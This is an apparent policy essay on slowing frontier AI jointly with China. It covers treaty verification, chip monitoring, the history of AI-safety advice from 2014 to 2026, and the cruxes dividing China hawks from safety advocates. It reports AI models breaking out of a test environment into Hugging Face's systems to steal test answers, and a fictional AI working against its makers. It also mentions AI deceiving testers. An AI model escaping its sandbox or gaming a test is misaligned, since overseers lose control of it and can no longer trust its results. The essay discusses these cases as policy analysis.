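One weakness of the treaty is that it leaves existing chips in use, so a country that withdrew could quickly resume large-scale training. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose much of the AI they already use. A secret state project or a country that never joined could also cause the treaty to fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

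By their estimate, a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years unless others joined. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's own idea of a pause also requires leading developers in several countries, including both the United States and China, to stop together with effective verification.

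### What inspectors would have to find

A country verifying a halt would have to look for hidden chips, forbidden uses of known chips, and forbidden research. Large sites are the easiest to find, because they use a lot of power and their chips come from few suppliers. But a thousand hidden H100s, about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, could complete a training run at the treaty's limit every 12 days. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips more than 30 years. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of catching a huge project but not a small one, so a low limit is useful mainly because it leaves a margin for missed violations.

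Inspectors would then have to tell whether known chips were training a new model or running an old one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time answering questions, just as it does in ordinary use. Research is even harder to monitor, since testing a new idea may take only a few people and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, and point out that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

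Checking compliance can expose secrets because the evidence is often what a rival wants to steal. To show that a chip is not training a forbidden model, a company may have to reveal what the chip is computing, including the model's design. A hostile power could use a full list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on hidden evidence. That may satisfy Americans who trust METR, but the Chinese government would have no reason to trust it.

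A partial solution is a tamper-resistant device on the chip that reports only whether the chip is doing something forbidden. Both governments would have to inspect the device's design to be sure it reported nothing else. China is already wary of such features, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20 chip. Leicht and Singer's interview describes the science of verification as nascent, and Singer says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

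### What the two governments have said

Beijing rejected Amodei's September essay within days. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and the foreign ministry called it fearmongering. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

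The usual objection in Washington is that slowing down would help China. Amodei answers that the United States can restrain China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is a good answer for a 60 to 90 day wait, which would set the United States back about a month each time on the figures above, but it is weaker for limits with no end date.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The plan would spare small companies, because it applies only near the frontier. But a rule that makes everyone slow down suits whichever company is ahead, and Anthropic is ahead. Karpf shares the suspicion but concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. Congress would answer much of both complaints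 if it wrote the rules without leaving the details to the companies. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), though the president could veto a bill.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September, they set up a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI must stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. None of these promises limits how fast either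 country develops AI.

### Whether chip controls rule out a deal

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complains that Amodei wants China to cooperate while trying to hold it back and widen the American lead. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) also accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

Export controls can coexist with cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western controls on technology exports stayed in force. But those controls had existed for decades, and the Soviet Union already had roughly as many missiles as it needed. China is still behind in AI and has more reason than the Soviet Union did to see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races until it has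 caught up and only then agrees to slow down, so controls that keep China behind could postpone an agreement.

Controls also have mixed effects on verification. If China has fewer chips, inspectors have fewer to count. But if controls push it to build its own chip industry, more of its chips will come from factories that the United States can't monitor.

The United States could offer to ease the controls by selling some chips to monitored data centres in exchange for inspections and limits on training. Beijing would then have something to gain from an agreement, but it would have little reason to believe the offer if American officials said their goal was permanent dominance. The controls would be the same under either policy, but they would serve to gain time for a deal only if the United States were willing to ease them.

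### What to try first

The United States could begin with measures that don't need China's consent and would do little harm if they failed. Security and chip controls come first because they give the country room to delay later. Rules for all American developers would follow, then joint work with China, shared limits, and a halt if the danger seemed great enough. But research on verification should start immediately because the later measures depend on it. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and training methods improve.

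Anthropic now publishes three measures that could show whether domestic rules are working: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its compute (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The rules would be failing if AI did more of the research while people checked less of it, even if every company obeyed the waiting period.

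| Order | Measure | Whose agreement it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better security and tighter chip controls | American government and developers | Chinese data centres hold more chips than known sales and production can explain, or stolen models appear |
| 2 | Embedded evaluators and a legal waiting period | Congress and the president | Evaluators' warnings change nothing, or developers split large upgrades into small ones |
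| 3 | An incident hotline and joint research on testing and verification | Both governments | A serious incident becomes public before either side reports it |
| 4 | Shared limits with inspections | Both governments | One side refuses inspectors, or a site uses power that its declared work can't explain |
| 5 | A verified halt | Both governments and nearly all others | Small training runs start to match models that once needed large ones, or a country outside the treaty builds a large cluster |

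## How AI safety thinkers changed their advice, 2014 to 2026

Advice from people who worry about AI safety changed twice between 2014 and 2026. Until about 2023, most of them opposed a race between nations to build advanced AI. Then a more influential group came to want democracies to lead, and in 2026 many in that group decided that those in the lead should slow down. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", but by November he was proposing a law to slow the whole American industry.

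### 2014 to 2018: principles against racing

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped the early debate. Its "common good principle" was that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom had worked with Armstrong and Shulman on a model in which close rivals cut safety to stay ahead, and he wanted developers to collaborate so that they would have less reason to hurry. As a first step, he suggested that companies promise to share any profits above some astronomical level, which would cost them almost nothing to promise because hardly any company expects to earn that much.

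These early commitments were weak because people could endorse the principle without giving anything up. Superintelligence seemed remote, and nobody knew who would build it.

In January 2017, participants at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles. One was that teams building AI should cooperate so that none would cut corners on safety standards. Another restated Bostrom's principle and added that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Read literally, the added words rule out a project to make the United States supreme. The signatories included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind.

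Talk of a race between countries grew in 2017, after China published its plan to become a world leader in AI and Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh responded in 2018 with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it breeds mistrust and makes cooperation look naive. They warned that a real race would also risk hasty development, and that victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands.

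OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, went further than any of these principles because it specified when one company would stop competing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would then start helping that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

The charter did not cover the case where the leading project was neither value-aligned nor careful, which is how most Americans in this debate see a Chinese project. OpenAI could therefore race China without breaking its promise. The year before, Altman had told American intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project."

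### 2021 to 2023: competition and caution

Some of the field's ideas reached officials in Washington before its advice did. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was among the officials behind the October 2022 export controls on chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China in particular. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, officials also took up the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term Bostrom's book had popularized.

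Bostrom had used the idea to argue for cooperation, while officials used it to argue for developing advanced AI first. The same logic supported a different conclusion because the situation had changed. When nobody knows who will win, everyone has a reason to agree to share. Once the United States was clearly ahead, Americans had more to lose from such an agreement.

In a 2021 blog post, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described two ways of thinking about powerful AI. People in the "competition" frame care most about who builds it and whose values it serves, while people in the "caution" frame care most that nobody builds it carelessly. The first group tends to want speed and a tough foreign policy, which the second group considers harmful. Karnofsky saw merit in both frames, but he feared that competition would get too much attention because people find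 it more exciting.

Karnofsky returned to the problem in *Racing Through a Minefield* (December 2022). He wrote that a careful developer might need to move quickly to stay ahead of a careless one, but that moving quickly also makes disaster more likely. Transformer notes that in 2025 he joined Anthropic, a company that had bet it could develop AI both quickly and safely.

Until then, few people in the field had seriously discussed slowing AI down. Many thought it impossible, or feared that proposing it would make enemies of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenged these views in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, also in December 2022. She pointed out that societies had held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power and several kinds of medical research and genetic engineering, often without a treaty. She also questioned whether AI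 was an arms race. If whoever builds advanced AI first is likely to die along with everyone else, a country can hold back out of self-interest, whatever its rivals do.

The case for slowing down reached the public three months later. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It did not mention China. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

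No leading developer paused. Some critics shared the signatories' fears. Nora Belrose, an alignment researcher, argued that year that a pause would hold back safety research, which needs strong models to study, and would push development into less careful countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary.

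### 2024 to mid-2026: the turn towards a democratic lead

In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Amodei called for democracies to lead in AI, Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness* in June and Amodei in his October proposal for a coalition of democracies. Both took misalignment seriously and expected extremely capable AI within a few years. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal piece that Amodei co-wrote, forecast that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. If AI was that close, the country that led in 2025 might still lead when it arrived, and there seemed to be little time to negotiate with Beijing.

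This turn began before the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American investors with its R1 model in January 2025, although people often date it to that event. The article in The Wall Street Journal appeared two weeks before R1, and the congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project two months before that. Amodei told ChinaTalk that newcomers had misread R1 and were amazed at how cheap it was because they hadn't noticed that costs had been falling for years.

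DeepSeek had more effect on politics. It released R1 on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and David Sacks, quoted in Transformer, cited the model as proof that Trump was right. Amodei drew a different lesson and called for tighter chip controls. The administration opened its AI plan that July by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

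The people worried about authoritarian states and the people worried about an AI race increasingly formed separate groups. *The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad*, a forum post by someone with both concerns, called this split a mistake because China's hostility does not affect how hard alignment is. The post opposed racing "on current evidence" but accepted that circumstances could leave no other choice.

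*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put that choice in a story. A committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that shows signs of working against its makers, with China about two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using the AI, which eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company shuts the AI down, and the United States gathers its computing power into one project to make up for the lost time. The United States starts with the same lead in both endings, so the outcome depends on whether it is willing to give up some of that lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

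Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rejected even the second ending's approach. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argued that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, so a democratic lead was worthless, and they wanted an international ban. That conclusion follows if failure is nearly certain, but most of the people they hoped to persuade thought the risk was about 10% or 20%.

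Meanwhile, Anthropic weakened its 2023 safety policy, which had committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company changed the rule so that it would delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) describes the change as removing a pledge to halt.

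A reasonable argument for the new rule is that a company that is behind achieves little by stopping alone. But if every company adopted the rule, only the leader would have to slow down, and even the leader could avoid doing so by claiming that a rival had caught up. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, had committed the company to give way to a safer project that was ahead of it. By May 2026, Anthropic was writing that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

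### July to December 2026: the turn towards slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code its staff merged, and called for a verifiable way to pause AI development. It still opposed pausing on its own. In a commentary on Amodei's later essay, Stephen Downes relays the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public debate the company wanted.

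The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist. It asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, on the grounds that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It also said that every company "and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

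That limited request helps to explain why so many people signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count that compared the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Soares thought the letter was decent "by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected that its opening line, which calls a better future "not guaranteed", was a strange way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation.

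The companies disagreed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* points out that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for their talk of "doom" on the day his chief scientist signed the letter. Amodei was still worried about China. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recalls that days before the letter Amodei was warning that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than America's.

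On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a thread, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the danger. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to develop advanced AI first. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI.

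Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of China" as a way to justify speed.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that this time senior people who were staying at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic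 had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Musk replied within an hour that "Dario is right", Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Hassabis followed that evening (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Two days later, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

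Amodei said two developments in the previous few months had changed his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Judging by his statements over the year, his position on China changed much less.

| 2026 | On slowing down | On China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" | Authoritarian countries would simply keep going |
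| June | Governments should be able to block unsafe models | Democracies should form a coalition and restrict China's access to chips |
| July | The world needs tools for pacing AI | The United States should crack down on large-scale distillation |
| September | Leading companies must slow down | They should slow by no more than their lead, and governments should seek an agreement they can verify |
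| November | A law should slow all the leading American developers, but a pause is "infeasible and undesirable" | The United States should keep its chip controls while it seeks cooperation |

In January Amodei had treated China's refusal to stop as a reason not to slow down at all, but by September he was treating it as a limit on how far to slow down. He had already suggested in early 2025 that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of that lead on safety. The lead had not grown since then, but he now expected safety work to achieve more in the time available because researchers had dangerous behaviour to study.

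Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed people could do so safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. This matters because Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no solution for aligning superintelligence.

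In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) drew a more drastic conclusion and urged researchers to quit. Two weeks earlier, on 23 September, he had told the UN Security Council that companies admit their products could be catastrophic but say they are "locked in a race" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). If many researchers quit, the companies would lose skilled people and some of their claim to be responsible. But the most worried researchers would probably quit first, leaving decisions to colleagues who worry less. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's public support for him suggest that pressure from outside and inside can work together.

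### Changed minds and new voices

Much of the turn towards a democratic lead in 2024 came from new people joining the debate rather than from earlier participants changing their minds. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and the members of the congressional commission came from business and national security, and were already concerned about China. Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI, but he was about 22 when his essays appeared and had no earlier record of opposing a race. Most of the people who had opposed racing in 2017 still opposed it in 2025, but they made up a smaller part of a much larger debate.

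The turn in 2026 involved more real changes of mind, most clearly Amodei's. Mowshowitz also changed his view. Before the Hugging Face attack, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down because it was too early and the available tools were poor. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models. He also quotes a commenter, Nick, who used to think a delay was pointless because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. Nick now thinks six more months could be decisive because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers much faster.

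Bengio had changed his mind earlier. He admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not bear the thought that his life's work might do harm. He could no longer do so after ChatGPT came out, and he signed the pause letter a few months later. Kokotajlo did not change his advice, but after the July letter he raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose a safer path.

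It is harder to tell whether the letter's signatories had changed their minds. Some had, but others may have held the same view for years and kept quiet until their chief executives signed too. Musk's views are even harder to classify. He signed the Asilomar principles and the pause letter, founded his own AI company within months of the pause letter, and then stayed out of industry calls for a slowdown until his three-word reply to Amodei.

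A few people have hardly changed their positions. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the language of racing in 2018 and still did in 2026. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, helped organise both the Asilomar principles and the pause letter, and he attacked the plan for a democratic coalition as soon as Amodei proposed it. Yudkowsky and Soares have moved from alignment research to campaigning for a ban, but they never thought one country's victory would help. They deserve some credit for predicting that capable AI would deceive its testers and break out of its limits. The incidents of 2026 do not settle their stronger claim, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

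### What best explains the turns

Shorter timelines can't explain the direction of the change, though they are the explanation people give most often. In early 2025 Amodei expected extremely capable AI by 2027 and concluded that the United States had to secure its lead. In 2026 he thought such AI was even closer and concluded that companies should slow down. If superintelligence is near, both loss of control and authoritarian dominance are more urgent, so a short timeline reinforces whichever position people already lean toward.

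New evidence better explains the second change. The people who changed their minds in 2026 mostly cite the same two developments, and they did so soon after learning of them. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before supports one of their reasons. The evidence mainly concerns the danger of misalignment, the subject on which their views changed most. It has little bearing on whether China would keep going, and Amodei's view on that question has changed little.

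Critics suspect commercial motives. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Amodei promised that developers could slow down together without losing their "commercial advantage". Aschenbrenner also profited from his warnings. Soon after publishing them, he started an investment fund, which Transformer says manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from a race.

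But commercial interest does not explain why rivals who were behind agreed with Amodei. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale because it had too much safety work to do. Nor does it explain Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI ones. Anthropic also lost customers through its hard line on China. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 it became the only leading developer to refuse service worldwide to companies majority-owned from restricted countries such as China. Commercial interest probably better explains what companies are willing to propose. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and since then it has mostly asked for rules that would bind them too.

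Politics explains more of the first change in advice than the second. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. Anyone who wanted chip controls or better security for safety reasons therefore had a motive to talk about China, and some may have come to believe their own argument. In 2026 the White House opposed a slowdown both before and after Amodei's essay. Public alarm after Coxon's resignation may have made the essay easier to publish, but Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks before Coxon left. Shultz reports that days after calling for a slowdown, Amodei told CBS News he still had "a hawkish position on China".

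## What divides China hawks from AI safety advocates

A *China hawk* thinks AI policy should prioritize outcompeting the Chinese state, while a safety advocate prioritizes keeping AI under control. Many people share some of both concerns, which is why Amodei can call for a slowdown and still describe himself as hawkish. Someone's camp is therefore a poor guide to what would change their mind.

### Finding the crux

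A *crux* is a belief that, if it changed, would change the conclusion. You can find someone's crux by asking, for each of their beliefs, whether they would still want the same policy if that belief were wrong.

Suppose two officials disagree about whether the developer should spend three months studying its odd new model. The hawk thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as loss of control and expects the study to remove a twentieth of the misalignment risk. The safety advocate thinks Chinese dominance would be 40% as bad and expects the study to remove a third of the risk. Both accept the earlier figures for everything else: waiting lowers the American chance of winning from 80% to 76%, and the misalignment risk without the study is 15%. The table gives the value of the better option first, then that of the other.

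| Chinese dominance compared with loss of control | Study removes a twentieth of the risk | Study removes a third of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Just as bad | Go ahead: 0.680 against 0.652 | Wait: 0.684 against 0.680 |
| 40% as bad | Go ahead: 0.782 against 0.775 | Wait: 0.814 against 0.782 |

The hawk and the advocate disagree about how much to expect from the study, and either official would change their mind about whether to wait if they came to share the other's expectations. Many people in AI safety call this kind of disagreement a *double crux*. The hawk would still go ahead after adopting the advocate's view of China, so arguing about Xinjiang would not bring the two officials closer to a decision.

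However, whether a question is a crux depends on a person's other beliefs. If both officials expected the study to remove a fifth of the risk, their different views of China would lead the hawk to go ahead and the advocate to wait.

Disputes that seem to be about China can also turn out to be about alignment. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, the main writer of the Trump administration's AI plan. The plan declares a race for "global dominance", but Ball said he didn't "really even know what losing the AI race to China means". He considered a technologically dominant China a bad scenario, but he was more afraid that a small group would run the state through its control of AI. He thought that licensing AI developers would make this more likely.

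Earlier in the debate, the host had asked both men how likely catastrophe was. Tegmark said the chance of losing control was over 90% if companies could keep releasing AI without safety standards. Ball said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. With estimates that far apart, they would disagree about banning superintelligence even if China had no AI industry.

Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own models, supports Tegmark on this point, but it does not support a figure as high as 90%.

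### Seven cruxes

The beliefs below are typical of each camp, and few people hold a whole column of them.

| Question | Typical hawk | Typical safety advocate | Observation that should move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will superintelligence come? | Soon enough that today's lead matters | Too soon to make it safe at the current pace | Whether AI keeps speeding up AI research or progress falls back to its 2024 pace |
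| How hard is alignment? | Engineers will fix faults as they appear | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence | Whether safety methods chosen in advance keep working on several generations of stronger models |
| Is a lead decisive? | A few months could bring lasting dominance | Rivals will catch up, or the AI itself will gain the advantage | Whether a lead of several months ever gives a country a military edge that rivals can't counter |
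| What does Beijing want? | To dominate, so it will race regardless | To stay in power, so it will restrain AI that threatens its rule | What Chinese developers do after a visible American slowdown |
| Can governments check an agreement? | China would cheat and inspectors would miss it | Large projects are hard to hide | Whether inspectors can find a secret test site that a government has set up for them |
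| How bad would Chinese dominance be? | Permanent tyranny, perhaps as bad as extinction | Terrible, but people would survive it | How Beijing treats countries that come to depend on its AI |
| Can people trust Washington with superintelligence? | Yes, because voters and courts restrain it | No, because a few people would escape those restraints | Whether Congress or a court can stop an AI project that the president wants |

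The two camps disagree least about when superintelligence will arrive. Aschenbrenner and Christiano both think it could come very soon, but Aschenbrenner wants to race and Christiano wants to slow down. Most people who doubt these short timelines belong to neither camp. Jeffrey Ding, for example, jokes in ChinAI that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away".

People disagree much more about Beijing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is that China would keep going if America slowed down. Tegmark agrees and repeats a story he heard from Elon Musk, who said he warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in the party's place. Their faces fell, and within about a month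 China issued what Tegmark calls its first AI regulations. The story is second-hand, and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but the motive it describes is plausible.

Some of these questions would be much easier to investigate than others. Two governments could run a trial inspection next year without signing a treaty, but nobody can safely test how China would behave if it dominated the world. People whose position depends on that second question may therefore never settle their disagreement.

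### Where people stand

Trump's remarks suggest that he worries little about misalignment. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He also blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". If misalignment won't happen, racing adds no risk, and even a small advantage over China is worth having. Evidence about misalignment would probably do more to change his mind than reassurance about China, especially since he is not consistently hawkish. Ball told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be the "most dovish president on China" for quite some time.

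Sacks objects mainly to government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for anything in return. He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Liability could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but it is poorly suited to loss of control, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts that would order payment might no longer exist.

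| Person | Main reason for their position | What they want | What complicates the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | The winner in AI wins everything, and the warnings are false | To keep the American lead with few rules | He let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and agreed with Xi that AI needs "joint guardrails" |
| Sacks | Approval rules would protect the largest companies | Product liability | He accepts that companies may slow down by choice |
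| Aschenbrenner | A short lead could be decisive | Secure laboratories and an American victory | He would spend part of the lead on alignment |
| Amodei | AI is speeding up its own development, but autocracies must not build it first | A legal slowdown at home and tighter chip controls | He belongs to both camps |
| Hendrycks | One country's attempt to build superintelligence threatens all the others | Deterrence through the threat of sabotage | He also wants America to compete in chips and military AI |
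| Toner | Chinese AI is weaker than it looks, so safety rules cost little | Regulation at home | Her research centre wants strong protection for American AI secrets |
| Ding | New technologies take decades to change economies and armies | Less alarm and more attention to adoption | He worries about Chinese surveillance |
| Tegmark | Nobody can yet control superintelligence | A ban until developers can show it is safe | He wants America to compete hard in AI that people can control |
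| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone | A worldwide halt | Yudkowsky would enforce it with air strikes |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a 2023 article for Foreign Affairs, she, Jenny Xiao and Ding argued that regulation would not make America lose its lead, because Chinese developers were weaker than they seemed. But CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* warns that superintelligence would "transform the international order", even if companies are too optimistic about when they can build it.

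People can oppose racing for incompatible reasons. Ding opposes it because he expects AI to change national power slowly. He also thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose it because they think the first superintelligence would kill everyone. Evidence that AI was rapidly improving itself would weaken Ding's argument and make theirs more urgent.

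Yudkowsky and Soares have more in common with Aschenbrenner than with Ding, since all three think superintelligence would be powerful enough to overwhelm any army. They disagree about alignment, which Aschenbrenner called "a solvable problem" in *Situational Awareness*. If he decided it wasn't solvable in time, he would have no reason to want America to build superintelligence first.

Party affiliation is also a poor predictor of which side someone takes. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as did the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Ball told 80,000 Hours that people who fear an AI catastrophe fit in better on the political right than on the left, where many critics of technology companies don't believe those companies can build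 anything so powerful.

### Two races in one hearing

Both camps often say "the race" without specifying which race they mean. This happened several times at a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network.

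Beall tried to prevent the confusion. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China: a familiar contest for economic, military and political advantage, and a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He warned of a possible crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one such as China.

Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, summarised Beall's warning as "if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis", and concluded, "We have got to win." But Beall had also warned about an American superintelligence, and winning the race would not prevent a crisis caused by one.

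Johnson then told Clark that safety and speed seemed to conflict, and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chance of winning. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts, and said, "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here." This is a reasonable answer about ordinary AI products, because customers prefer reliable ones, but it does not work for superintelligence. A hidden fault could kill people who never bought the product, and looking for it could use up months of America's lead.

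Johnson wanted to believe Clark but asked Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" reduce speed. Mahnken feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. But according to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America.

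Clark and Mahnken seemed to disagree about whether safety reduces speed, but both were talking about ordinary AI. Mahnken's main worry about Chinese military AI was that commanders would trust it too much and start a war they couldn't win. He never said how he would weigh speed against the danger of an AI that nobody could control.

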